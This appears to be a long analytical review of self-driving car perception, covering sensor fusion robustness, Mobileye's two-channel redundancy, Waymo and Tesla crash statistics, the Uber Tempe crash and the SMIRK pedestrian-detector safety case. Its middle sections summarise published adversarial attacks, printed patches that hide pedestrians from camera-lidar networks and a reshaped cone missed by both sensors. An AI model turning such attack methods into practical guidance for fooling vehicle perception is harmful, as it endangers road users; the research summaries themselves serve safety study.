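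These results don't show that radar in general is a poor backup. The radars in nuScenes produce few points, and newer imaging radars produce far more. Removing 70 percent of the points is a milder test than it sounds. If the removal was random, a car that returned five points would still have had at least one left 83 percent of the time. The researchers used existing networks without retraining them for disturbed images, which a carmaker could do. They also didn't test conditions that disturb both sensors together, such as heavy rain. Mean average precision counts a parked car far from the road as much as one in the self-driving car's path, so a fall of a quarter in the score can't be read as an equal rise in crashes.

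As a remedy, Zhou and colleagues suggest that the software should continually estimate how reliable each sensor is. It could compare the two distances to an object and divide the difference by their combined uncertainty. If the camera gives 60 m, give or take 5 m, and the radar 40 m, give or take 0.5 m, the difference is 3.6 times the combined uncertainty, so one of them is almost certainly wrong. If the software had predicted 41 m from the last few frames, the camera would probably be the one in error, and the network could give it less weight. This would partly answer Tesla's objection that a car cannot determine which sensor is right. Zhou and colleagues present the idea as a direction for research and did not build or test it.

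### Camera attacks on networks that also use lidar

Lidar is a more useful addition to cameras than the radar in nuScenes. *Fusion is Not Enough* (Cheng, Choi and colleagues, 2023) lists the mean average precision of one network, BEVFusion-PKU, as 0.227 with cameras alone, 0.649 with lidar alone and 0.679 with both. Most of such a network's accuracy evidently comes from lidar, so the network might withstand a bad camera image.

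Cheng and colleagues attacked six camera-lidar networks through the camera alone, using printed patterns called adversarial patches. To design them, they first ran a program that could alter any part of the image but was penalised for each area it changed. The areas it still altered were where a patch would do most damage. These areas included the road and the background in two of the networks, and were mainly the objects in the other four.

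A patch on the road therefore affected the first two networks but hardly changed the results of the other four. BEVFusion-PKU's score on the test scenes fell from 0.824 to 0.353, and its average precision for pedestrians from 0.990 to 0.242. When the researchers attached the patch to the object they wanted to hide, all six networks failed. The object's average confidence score fell from 0.728 to 0.156, below the 0.3 needed for a detection. The score from a camera-only network tested for comparison fell further, from 0.955 to 0.095, so the lidar reduced the drop, but not enough for the networks to detect the object.

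The patch would not have affected a network that used only lidar, since a flat print hardly changes an object's shape. In normal conditions, the cameras raised BEVFusion-PKU's score by only 0.03, yet they let an attacker hide a pedestrian whom the lidar measured correctly.

Cheng and colleagues also added random noise to the data from each sensor in turn, and noise in the lidar data harmed the networks' performance much more than noise in the images. From that test alone, camera errors would have seemed almost harmless. A network can therefore tolerate random errors in a sensor's data and still be vulnerable to errors designed to fool it. Zhou and colleagues' radar tests used disturbances that were not designed for a particular network, so they don't show how well a network would withstand ones that were.

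The experiments were mostly digital, and no car drove towards the patch with both sensors running. The road patch was designed for a known place where the car stands still, such as a junction. For the physical test, the researchers photographed pedestrians with and without a patch and put these photographs into 30 recorded frames. They kept the original lidar data, which came from other pedestrians in similar positions. The average confidence fell from 0.672 without the patch to 0.217 with it.

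### Mobileye's two channels

Mobileye, the Israeli maker of driver-assistance cameras, has for years promoted separate sensor channels under the name True Redundancy. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (Weast, 2020) presents the argument on behalf of Intel, which owned Mobileye at the time. A merged system built to rely on all its sensors may be unable to interpret the road when mud covers a lens or metal plates interfere with the radar. Weast therefore proposed building one car that could drive on cameras alone and another that could drive on radar and lidar alone, then putting both systems into the same car.

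According to Mobileye's *True Redundancy*, the company has built both development cars. Each channel has to detect everything the car needs and produce its own complete model of the surroundings. The radar-lidar channel cannot fully do this, because neither sensor can detect the colour of a traffic light, but it is a reasonable aim for vehicles and pedestrians.

Weast estimates that a human driver causes an injury crash about once in 50,000 hours. A driverless car that failed only once in a million hours would be 20 times better, but a million such cars would still have an accident every hour. He therefore sets a goal of 10 million hours between perception failures. He counts only failures that would stop the car from keeping a safe distance from others, so overlooking an object 50 m off the road would not count.

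Testing a single system for 10 million hours at 30 mph would take 300 million miles. (Weast gives 30 billion, apparently by mistake.) With two independent channels, each would need to reach only 10,000 hours, because the chance that both fail in the same hour would be

1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/100,000,000.

That is ten times better than the goal, and a fleet of 100 cars could test each channel in a few months. Mobileye still makes this argument. It says each channel needs tens of thousands of hours of test data, while a merged system would need hundreds of millions, and all of it again after every software update. Amnon Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive, adds that if one channel fails, the car can continue on the other, but a car with a merged system would have to stop at once.

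The multiplication works only if the car brakes whenever either channel detects an obstacle, which means that false detections from both channels add up. Weast accepts this because false braking is uncomfortable but causes no crash as long as other drivers keep a safe distance. Many drivers on a busy motorway follow more closely than that.

Giving one sensor priority would reduce false braking but also remove much of the protection a second sensor provides. Cheng and colleagues suggest that an earlier attack on lidar alone succeeded against Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, because Apollo gave more weight to lidar than to the camera.

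With three independent channels, the car could follow the majority. It would then miss an obstacle only if two channels missed it, which would happen about three times in 100 million at the same miss rate. It would brake for nothing only if two channels made the same false detection. In an undated fact sheet, Mobileye proposed three levels of redundancy ahead of the car and two elsewhere, using cameras and radars on all sides and one forward lidar. The second channel to the sides and rear would then be radar alone.

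Mobileye has since qualified the argument from failure rates. *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, by Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (November 2024), describes a long average time between failures as critical but not sufficient. A system could meet the average and still make a kind of error that no careful driver would make. The paper therefore also calls on the company to eliminate "unreasonable risk" and to be open about where it draws the line. Mobileye now also advocates an arrangement it calls Primary, Guardian, and Fallback, in which, as the names suggest, one component checks the main system's output and another is ready to replace that system.

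Mobileye currently describes the camera channel as the "backbone" of its two-channel system. The company also uses the camera channel's technology without the second channel in SuperVision, a driver-assistance system.

### When both channels miss together

The calculation depends on independence, and even a small departure from it changes the result enormously. Suppose each channel misses one obstacle in 10,000, and a fraction s of those misses have a cause that affects both channels. With p for the miss rate of one channel, the chance that both miss the same obstacle is about

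s · p + (1 − s)² · p².

The first term is the shared misses and the second is pure coincidence.

| Share of misses with a common cause | Both channels miss one obstacle in |
|---|---|
| None | 100 million |
| 0.1% | 9 million |
| 1% | 1 million |
| 10% | 100,000 |

If only 1 percent of the misses share a cause, both channels miss together a hundred times as often as multiplying their miss rates would predict. Shared causes also reduce the benefit of improving the channels. Making both ten times as reliable would reduce joint misses a hundredfold if the misses were independent, but only about tenfold if 1 percent still shared a cause.

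Even without a shared defect, two channels can miss the same obstacle more often than multiplying their miss rates suggests if both perform poorly in the same situations. Suppose each channel misses one obstacle in 10,000, and half of its misses occur in the 1 percent of driving that takes place in heavy rain. Each then misses one obstacle in 200 in the rain. Even if the misses in the rain are independent of each other, both channels will miss the same obstacle about once in 4 million cases overall, 25 times as often as the one in 100 million that multiplying their overall miss rates gives.

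How long a failure lasts also matters. If each channel fails at random once in 10,000 hours and stays out for T hours, the failures overlap about 2T/10,000² times an hour. For half-hour failures, this gives Weast's 100 million hours between overlaps. Failures lasting one second would overlap far less often. But if a damaged sensor stayed out for ten hours and the car kept driving, both channels would be out together once in 5 million hours, which falls short of his goal.

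Cameras and radar often fail for different physical reasons, but lidar, like cameras, is weak in fog, dust and rain. Two kinds of sensor can also fail together if they depend on the same power supply or the same outdated map, or if the same rare objects are missing from the training data for both.

### A traffic cone that neither sensor detects

An attacker can also deliberately use a single cause to produce errors in both sensors. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) did this in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* by changing an object's shape, which affects both the camera's picture and the lidar's measurements. They targeted Apollo and Autoware.AI, two open-source driving systems that use separate networks for the camera and the lidar and combine the results by fixed rules.

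The team started with a computer model of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone 1 m high. A program calculated what the camera and lidar would record, and how moving each point on the surface slightly would change the two networks' scores. It then moved the points in the directions that lowered both scores, by no more than 2 cm along each axis, and repeated the process. The result looked like a slightly battered cone.

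Cao and colleagues inserted the altered objects into 100 recorded road scenes in which the networks had detected the normal versions. Both networks missed the cones and benches every time, and a child-sized toy car at least 91 percent of the time. Random dents of similar size hid the cone from both networks in only 8 percent of scenes, so most of the effect came from the calculated shape. When neither network detected an object, no rule for comparing their results could have revealed it.

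In a simulator, a car driven by Apollo at 30 km/h hit the altered cone in all 100 runs but stopped for a normal cone every time. An attacker could fill the altered cone with granite or metal to make the collision dangerous.

The physical tests were more limited. The researchers drove a car with a lidar past a 3D-printed cube 75 cm wide. An older Apollo lidar network detected the cube in one of 108 frames, compared with 84 of 99 for an ordinary box. They then lost access to the car, so to test both sensors they printed a cone at less than a sixth of its real size and placed it on a paper road in front of a lidar and a phone camera. Both networks missed the cone at 18 of 20 positions.

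The attack required full knowledge of both networks, although objects designed for one pair also fooled other pairs about 75 percent of the time. The best of the simple defences tested still let 66 percent of the attacks through. Cao and colleagues thought adding radar might make the attack harder, but they pointed out that an object's shape also affects its radar echoes. The metal-covered signs that hid a car from a radar network show that radar can be attacked too.

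The experiment shows that separate networks can fail together. Multiplying their miss rates is meaningless for an attack of this kind, because the same object causes both misses. The experiment does not show how often both sensors miss ordinary objects.

### What evidence of independence exists

Mobileye argues that dividing the system by type of sensor makes the two channels more independent, so that the system's chance of missing a critical object is the product of the two channels' chances. In public, it supports this with reasoning about the sensors and gives no count of how often both channels missed the same object. It may well have such data, since its test cars can run both channels at once.

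Academic research has done little to fill the gap. Khan and colleagues surveyed 48 studies of attacks and found only seven that examined systems combining several sensors, and some of those seven attacked just one sensor. Only 15 of the 48 included real-world tests. Researchers who had fooled a single sensor often recommended adding others, usually without checking whether that would stop their own attack. Khan and colleagues say the gap exists partly because attacking two sensors at once takes more equipment and precise timing, and because carmakers rarely let outsiders study how their systems combine data.

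They also ran a small demonstration, inserting a picture of a pedestrian into recorded camera images and a matching cluster of points into the lidar data. They report that this can make a merged system detect a person who is not there. This is weak evidence of a flaw in fusion, because any system should report a pedestrian when both sensors record one. An attacker would find it harder to produce both false signals on a real road, and they did not attempt this.

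Directly measuring whether the two channels fail independently takes about as long as testing the whole car. If each channel fails once in 10,000 hours, meeting Weast's 10-million-hour goal requires that no more than one camera failure in 1,000 coincide with a failure of the radar-lidar channel. To show this with 95 percent confidence, a company would have to collect about 3,000 camera failures and find that none coincided with a radar-lidar failure. At one camera failure per 10,000 hours, that takes 30 million hours of driving, the same as demonstrating the goal for the complete system without assuming independence. The test time Mobileye promises to save therefore depends on accepting independence largely for reasons other than direct measurement.

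Cheaper tests can at least reveal when the two channels' errors are not independent. Engineers can record both channels in heavy rain, dust and low sun, and count brief misses, which are far more common than dangerous ones. If each channel misses a pedestrian in 1 percent of frames and their errors are independent, both should miss the same pedestrian in about one frame in 10,000. If both miss the pedestrian in one frame in 1,000, their errors are clearly linked, and the engineers can look for the cause. Finding no link would be encouraging, but it would be little evidence against rare causes that nobody had thought to include in the test.

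## Robotaxis with cameras alone and robotaxis that add radar and lidar

Tesla and Waymo both carry passengers in cars with nobody at the wheel. Tesla's robotaxis rely on cameras, while Waymo's also have radar and lidar. Waymo reports crash rates far below those of human drivers, but this doesn't prove that a driverless car needs more than cameras, because the two services differ in many other ways. Tesla has also driven too few miles without a human supervisor on board for anyone to calculate a precise crash rate.

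### The two services in late 2026

Tesla began removing the human safety monitors from its robotaxis on 22 January 2026, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), an analyst's newsletter that tallies the crash reports companies send to NHTSA. Tesla reported 380,000 driverless miles in late July and more than a million on 3 September, according to *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026). The same day, it put the Cybercab, a car designed as a robotaxi, into service in Austin. By the end of September the total was about 2 million miles (nearly 3.2 million km), according to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026).

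Waymo has run a public driverless service since 2020. It had about 4,000 cars in October 2026, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (Dimauro, 2026). *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) counts 15 metropolitan areas. The table's fleet figure for Tesla is NHTSA's estimate of the number of robotaxis covered by a petition about speeding in school zones, and some of those cars may not be in service. Tesla (2026) lists three launches in Florida in July.

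| | Tesla Robotaxi | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Cameras | Cameras, radar and lidar |
| Fleet, October 2026 | About 1,000 | About 4,000 |
| Places | Austin, three Florida cities and others | 15 US metropolitan areas |
| Driverless miles | Nearly 2 million, to September 2026 | 271.3 million, to June 2026 |
| Remote staff | Sometimes drive the car | Advise the car |

Engineers distinguish remote assistance, in which a person gives the car information or advice, from remote driving, in which a person steers and brakes. Motorhead found five Tesla reports in which a remote operator was driving the robotaxi when it crashed, three of them after January 2026. In four, the car had stopped or could not continue by itself when the operator took over. None of the more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox since 2021 describes a crash with a remote operator driving.

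### How Waymo reduced its sensors

Waymo's fifth-generation car has 40 cameras, lidars and radars in total, and its sixth-generation car has 23. Highways News' *Waymo begins fully autonomous operations with sixth-generation Driver* reports that the number of cameras fell from 29 to 13 and the number of lidars from five to four. Both generations have six radars.

Waymo made most of the reduction by using sharper cameras. Waymo (2026) explains that its new 17-megapixel cameras can cover the surroundings with fewer units than 5- or 8-megapixel ones. At the same aspect ratio, a 17-megapixel image is about 1.8 times as many pixels wide as a 5-megapixel one, so a camera can cover about 110° instead of 60° with the same number of pixels per degree. The drawback is that dirt on one lens blocks more of the view, so the cleaning systems built into Waymo's sensors matter more.

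The company also moved more of the processing onto its own chips and took advantage of falling lidar and radar prices. Short-range lidars measure the distance to people and objects beside the car with centimetre accuracy, for example when a passenger opens a door.

Most of Waymo's published safety record comes from its older cars. The company had driven nearly 200 million driverless miles by February 2026, when it announced that its sixth-generation cars would start driverless operation. Those miles are more than 70 percent of the total to June.

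### Crash rates for Waymo and Tesla

Waymo compares its driverless cars with human drivers on surface streets in the same areas, counting crashes regardless of who was at fault. The table gives crashes per million miles to June 2026.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
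| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

These rates correspond to about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo also counts seven crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with an expected 93. An earlier peer-reviewed paper by the company's researchers, covering the first 56.7 million miles, found a similar 92 percent reduction in such crashes, according to Waymo's summary.

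The reduction is much smaller for rear-end collisions. Waymo had 88 that involved injuries, about half of all its injury crashes, compared with the 169 predicted by the benchmark. These include crashes in which another driver ran into the Waymo, which better perception can do little to prevent.

An independent comparison by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), covers about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers read the crash reports and counted only crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 of these, a rate 68 percent below that of human drivers, and its rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower.

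IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 35 percent lower than that of human drivers in San Francisco and 4 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, but the two San Francisco figures measure different outcomes over different periods. Waymo also gives more weight to the human crash rate in the districts where its cars drive most, which raises the benchmark if those districts are busier. That adjustment is reasonable, but the size of Waymo's advantage depends partly on such choices. IIHS and Waymo nearly agree on the overall reduction in injury crashes, at 81 and 82 percent, which is strong evidence that the advantage is real.

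Tesla's record is much harder to interpret. Motorhead counts 43 robotaxi crashes since July 2025, 24 of them involving driverless cars. Driverless crashes rose from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September. Mileage rose even faster, so the rate fell from roughly 20 crashes per million miles up to July to roughly 10 in August and September, based on the totals Tesla announced. Motorhead, however, treats the rise in crashes as a deterioration.

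Neither rate is directly comparable with human crash rates, because companies report many minor bumps that human drivers would not. IIHS judged that only 22 percent of the reports it examined, from several companies, described crashes serious enough that a person would report them to the police. If that share applied to Tesla, about five of its 24 driverless crashes would qualify, or 2.6 per million miles. The IIHS figures imply rates of about 1.3 for Waymo and 4 for human drivers. With only five crashes, the 95 percent confidence interval for Tesla runs from about 0.8 to 5.8, so its true rate could be lower than Waymo's or higher than that of human drivers.

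In July, Tesla's AI chief said the company's robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). At Waymo's benchmark of 3.25 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers in Austin, people driving that distance would have about 1.2 injury crashes on average and a 29 percent chance of having none.

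Raw crash counts can mislead in the other direction. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) describes the car's first two months in service. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* adds that four of the eight crashes happened in driverless service, at about 8 km/h or less. The two crashes with reported injuries happened during high-speed tests with a driver on board.

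### Why the sensors cannot take all the credit

Like Waymo's cars, a robotaxi without lidar would not get drunk, fall asleep or look at a phone, and its designers could make it obey the speed limit. These advantages over human drivers probably prevent many crashes, including some at junctions, where Waymo reports 96 percent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers. So comparing Waymo with human drivers cannot show how much lidar and radar contribute to its safety.

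Comparing Waymo with Tesla avoids that problem but introduces others. Waymo's cars also use detailed custom maps, which they match with sensor data to work out their exact position, according to Automotive Dive. A map can show where a kerb or traffic light is before any sensor detects it. Waymo has also operated driverless cars for several years longer than Tesla, so it has had more time to find and correct errors unrelated to sensors.

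Waymo and Tesla also drive different routes. Austin would be the best place to compare them, since both operate there. Waymo has driven 21 million miles in the city and reports 0.52 injury crashes per million miles. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, puts its Austin fleet at more than 300 cars. But Tesla's announced totals combine all its cities, so they can't be compared with Waymo's Austin figures. A fair comparison would also need to match streets, speeds and times of day, because a car that stays on quiet roads in daylight will have fewer crashes regardless of its sensors.

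The comparison may understate the value of Waymo's extra sensors. The cities in its published data get almost no snow, so the figures include few of the conditions in which radar should help most.

Remote help can also hide perception errors. If a car stops because it cannot interpret a scene and a person tells it how to proceed, the error does not appear in crash statistics. Two fleets could have the same crash rate even if one needed help ten times as often.

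Reporting rules create further differences, because companies must report crashes to NHTSA but not miles. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage by city so that outsiders can calculate crash rates, while Tesla has occasionally announced totals. IIHS notes that a minor impact can damage a driverless car's expensive sensors and push the repair cost above the reporting threshold. A bump that breaks a Waymo's lidar might therefore count as a reportable crash when the same bump to a Tesla would not.

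Empty cars are another possible source of error, because they have no passengers to injure in a crash. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars carry no passenger for nearly half of their miles in California. This probably explains only a small part of Waymo's low injury rate, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes with airbag deployments fell by about as much as injury crashes.

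### How many miles it takes to measure deaths

Deaths are so rare per mile that measuring even a large fleet's fatality rate takes years. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how many miles the measurement would require, using the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

If a fleet's true rate is F deaths per mile and deaths occur independently, the chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−Fn). To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is no worse than F, the fleet must drive far enough without a death that this chance falls to 5 percent:

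n = ln(20) / F = 3.0 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

Tesla's 2 million miles are less than 1 percent of those 275 million. Even a fleet with ten times the 2013 average death rate would have an 80 percent chance of driving 2 million miles without a death. At September's pace of roughly a million miles a month, Tesla would need more than 20 years to reach 275 million, though its fleet is growing fast.

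Waymo's 271.3 million miles come very close to the required distance, but that distance assumes no deaths. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another vehicle died. The Waymo did not cause the crash, but the national rate includes deaths regardless of fault. The required distance rises to about 435 million miles with one death and about 578 million with two. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to test for a difference in fatal crashes.

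Meeting this standard would show only that a fleet is no worse than the average driver. If the fleet's true rate were 20 percent lower, it would have to drive about 5 billion miles before the difference was clearly distinguishable from chance. The national average is also an imperfect benchmark for cars that drive mostly on city streets, because it includes rural roads and motorways.

Software updates make the problem worse, because each version may drive differently. In the first half of 2026, Waymo drove roughly 15 million miles a month. If a fleet that size received new software every two months, each version would drive about 30 million miles. Even if there were no deaths, the company could show only that the version's death rate was below about 10 per 100 million miles, nine times the human rate. Crash data from older versions are still useful if little has changed, but the company needs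 other evidence that an update has not introduced a new fault.

Waymo combines all its software versions in its safety data because, it says, dividing the miles by version would make the results less certain. It approves each new version separately, using simulations and other tests. Less severe crashes are common enough to reveal a problem earlier. At its current rate, Waymo would expect about 20 injury crashes over 30 million miles, so a version that doubled the rate would probably be noticeable.

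### When the car detects an obstacle but misjudges it

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, had cameras, radar and lidar, and a human operator sat at the wheel. According to the NTSB's 2019 report, the radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact and the lidar 5.2 seconds before. The car was then travelling at 44 mph and was more than 100 m away from her. Hard braking would have stopped it in about 30 m.

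The software labelled Herzberg a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a bicycle, and switched between labels several times. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions when predicting her path. It therefore often treated her as stationary or as travelling along the next lane, even though a few seconds of tracking would have shown her crossing towards the car. Uber had not designed the system to expect pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and the system never classified her as a pedestrian.

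The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed a one-second delay to avoid needless emergency braking. During the delay, the system checked the hazard and the operator could take over. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph; hard braking at the start of the delay would have reduced the impact speed to about 20 mph. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by a mobile phone, and that Uber's inadequate safety procedures contributed.

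Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking system while Uber's test system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with the simpler braking system turned on. The car avoided the collision in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three.

In a less serious case in May 2024, a Waymo car with no passengers hit a telephone pole at about 8 mph while pulling over in Phoenix. Waymo recalled 672 cars to update their software and maps. According to the company's recall report, the perception system had given the pole a low "damage score", an estimate of how much harm hitting an object would do. The map also lacked a hard edge between the pole and the road. More precise distance measurements would not have corrected either error.

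In May 2025 Waymo recalled 1,212 cars after 16 collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. The cars may have failed to detect some of these barriers, since a thin chain is difficult for any sensor to detect. Software can also misjudge whether a larger barrier, such as a gate, blocks the way.

In December 2025 Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars because they could drive past stopped school buses. Austin's school district had reported 19 cases, including several after Waymo first updated the software. A school bus is one of the easiest objects on the road to detect, but the car also has to recognise the flashing red lights and extended stop arm, and then wait. Radar cannot detect whether the lights are flashing, so adding more radar would not have solved the problem.

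None of these cases shows that radar or lidar is useless. In Tempe, the two sensors gave Uber's software several seconds' warning in the dark. The software failed to use that time, and a camera-only system with the same faults could have made the same mistakes.

### Cost, scale and overlapping sensors

Tesla's main argument for using cameras alone is that it can build a cheap car in large numbers. According to 苏, Tesla's Texas factory has equipment to build more than 125,000 Cybercabs a year. Tesla also has 1.74 million active subscriptions to supervised FSD, and those customers' cars can supply examples of unusual situations for training.

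At the lidar prices given earlier, $500 to $5,000 each, Waymo's four lidars would cost $2,000 to $20,000 per car. Over 200,000 miles, that is 1 to 10 cents a mile. One cent would hardly affect a taxi fare, but ten could matter to a company competing on price. The cost matters more for privately owned cars, which spend most of the day parked, and Tesla wants to use much the same technology in those cars as in its robotaxis.

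Waymo has so far built the larger fleet despite its more expensive sensors. It wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later, according to Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*. But Waymo has removed 17 sensors from each car, acknowledging that hardware costs affect how fast it can expand.

Waymo argues that overlapping sensors let the car keep perceiving its surroundings when one type works poorly. NHTSA is investigating crashes of supervised Teslas in glare and fog, and radar could well help in those conditions if the software uses its data well. But Waymo's crash rates do not show how much each sensor contributes.

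Waymo could measure that contribution by replaying its recordings without the lidar and radar data and counting how many more objects the software missed. To make the test fair to Tesla's approach, Waymo would first have to retrain the software to work with cameras alone, since a network that has learned to rely on lidar will perform badly without it. Because the streets, weather and maps would be the same for both versions, any difference in missed or false detections would come mainly from the sensors. The test would not give a crash rate, because braking or steering during a replay cannot change what happens next in the recording.

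## A safety case for a learned pedestrian detector

Waymo can compare its cars with human drivers because the cars have covered 271 million driverless miles. A company with a new detector has no such record, so it must make a safety case before using the detector. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Carmakers rarely publish theirs, but Borg, Henriksson and colleagues published a complete one for the learned part of SMIRK, a small pedestrian-braking system, in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), along with the system's code and data.

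### Errors without a broken part

An engineer can specify exactly what an ultrasonic parking sensor must do. For example, it might have to measure the distance to a flat wall between 15 cm and 5 m away, to within a few centimetres. If the sensor passes at both ends of that range, in heat and in cold, it will almost certainly work in between, because the echo's delay changes smoothly with distance. The sensor can still break, but its maker can measure how often. If 1,000 sensors run for 10,000 hours each and one breaks, the failure rate is about one per 10 million hours.

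Nobody can write an equally complete specification of "pedestrian". It would have to cover a person in a wheelchair, a child on someone's shoulders and a man carrying a mattress. Engineers instead train the network on examples. Its output can change abruptly between two images that look the same to a person, as the Tencent team found when faint noise started a Tesla's wipers. A network can therefore miss a pedestrian while every chip and cable works. It will make the same mistake in every car that runs the same software, so installing a second copy gives no protection against it.

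Engineers call the first kind of problem a fault: something does not work as designed. The second is insufficient performance, where everything works as designed but the design is not good enough for the situation. Simpler systems have this second problem too. For example, a cruise control may ignore a stationary car because its software is designed to discard stationary radar echoes. But an engineer can read that rule in the software and warn drivers about it in the manual, whereas engineers usually discover a network's weaknesses only through tests or crashes.

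### How SMIRK decides to brake

The Swedish research institute RISE and several engineering companies built SMIRK to run in a driving simulator. It brakes for pedestrians on country roads and leaves the rest of the driving to a human. The decision takes five steps:

1. The radar tracks an object ahead, and the software calculates the time to collision, assuming that neither the car nor the object changes speed or direction.
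2. If that time is under four seconds, a neural network, a small version of the public detector YOLO, searches the latest camera image for a pedestrian.
3. If it finds one, a second network checks whether that part of the image resembles the training images.
4. A few fixed rules reject impossible results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air.
5. If the detection passes every check, the car brakes as hard as it can.

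SMIRK thus brakes only when radar and camera agree, which prevents many false alarms but adds the radar's misses to the camera's.

The team kept SMIRK's operational design domain as small as possible. The road is a single lane of asphalt with clear markings, a gravel shoulder and green fields on both sides. The car drives at up to 70 km/h in clear daylight with clean sensors, and there is no other traffic. There is at most one pedestrian, who is upright and either stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h. Even with these limits, the safety case needed 34 documents and data sets. They follow AMLAS, a method from the University of York for building safety cases for machine learning.

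### One requirement from hazard to evidence

The team first held a workshop to identify hazards and settled on two. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, which could easily be fatal, though the driver could still brake. It might also brake for no reason, which they judged slightly less severe but almost impossible for the driver to counteract. This helps explain why the limit on false detections is much stricter than the limit on misses.

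To address both hazards, the team required SMIRK to brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. For the missed pedestrian, this meant that the camera software must identify a pedestrian whenever the radar indicates less than four seconds to collision. To make this measurable, the team allowed the software to miss pedestrians within 50 m in no more than 7 percent of images.

The simulator had eight human figures, and the team recorded each one in 616 scenarios, crossing the road at various angles and speeds or walking along it, at distances of 10 to 100 m. They also recorded five plain shapes, such as cones and cubes, that SMIRK should not brake for. They trained the network on three of the figures (a man in casual clothes, a businessman and a woman in business-casual clothes) and one shape, the cylinder. They held back a businesswoman, a child, a male construction worker,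 a cube and a pyramid for the final test. Engineers who had not helped develop the network ran this test on 208,884 images.

Within 50 m, the software missed a pedestrian in 2,927 of 92,592 images, or 3.2 percent, so it met the requirement. The table gives this result and three others, with and without the check for unfamiliar images.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | Detector with check |
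|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections, within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per 100 images, within 80 m | At most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

NHTSA has had to demand counts like these from Tesla. Borg and colleagues published theirs, so outsiders can check their argument, which has at least two weak points.

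The team adapted its limits, including the 7 percent limit on the miss rate, from earlier research and did not derive them from an acceptable number of crashes. A miss rate per image is also a poor measure of how many pedestrians the software will fail to detect in time. A rate of about 7 percent could mean that the software misses every pedestrian in 7 percent of images but still detects each of them in time from the other images. It could also mean that the software misses the same one pedestrian in 14 in every image, in which case the car will hit that person unless the driver brakes.

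The requirement for five-image sequences is meant to rule out such long gaps. It allows two or more misses in at most 1 percent of sequences. The complete software had them in 2.3 percent, so it does not meet the requirement. Borg and colleagues reported a pass because they compared the result with a limit of 3 percent. This may be a mistake in the paper, but a safety case is supposed to prevent such mistakes, and readers can find this one only because the paper gives both limits.

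### The check that rejected a road worker

The check for unfamiliar images uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture to a small set of numbers and then rebuilds the picture from them. Because it was trained only on the training images, it rebuilds similar pictures well and others badly. SMIRK crops the image to the detected pedestrian, passes the crop through the autoencoder and measures how much the rebuilt version differs from the original. If the difference is too large, SMIRK does not brake. The team switched the check off for objects closer than 10 m, where it could not reliably distinguish cylinders from people.

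Without the check, the detector exceeded the limit on false detections, with 330 within 80 m. The check removed 307 of them, including every one caused by a cube or pyramid. The table understates how much trouble those shapes gave the detector, because 97 percent of the test images contained a pedestrian. Fewer than 6,000 images within 80 m did not, and the detector alone mistook a shape for a person in about 5 percent of them.

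But the check also rejected real pedestrians. Within 50 m, misses rose from 165 to 2,927, and 2,546 of the 2,762 extra misses were of the construction worker. The autoencoder had been trained on people in casual and business dress, which probably explains why it rejected him in work clothes. The three test figures appeared about equally often, so roughly 29,000 images showed the worker within 50 m. The software missed him in about 9 percent of them, more than the 7 percent limit. Borg and colleagues also required the software to identify pedestrians whatever their appearance. They examined children in detail as the most troublesome group but did not do the same for the worker, and the overall average hid his high miss rate.

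Once the check rejects an object, even wrongly, SMIRK ignores it for the rest of the encounter. SMIRK did brake for the worker in all four of the main simulated drives that included him, so the weakness does not appear every time.

A more basic limit is that the check runs only after the detector has found a pedestrian, so it can cancel braking but never cause it. If the detector misses an unfamiliar-looking person, the check never runs. Making the check stricter would further reduce false braking but could only increase the number of missed pedestrians.

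### What the simulation leaves unproved
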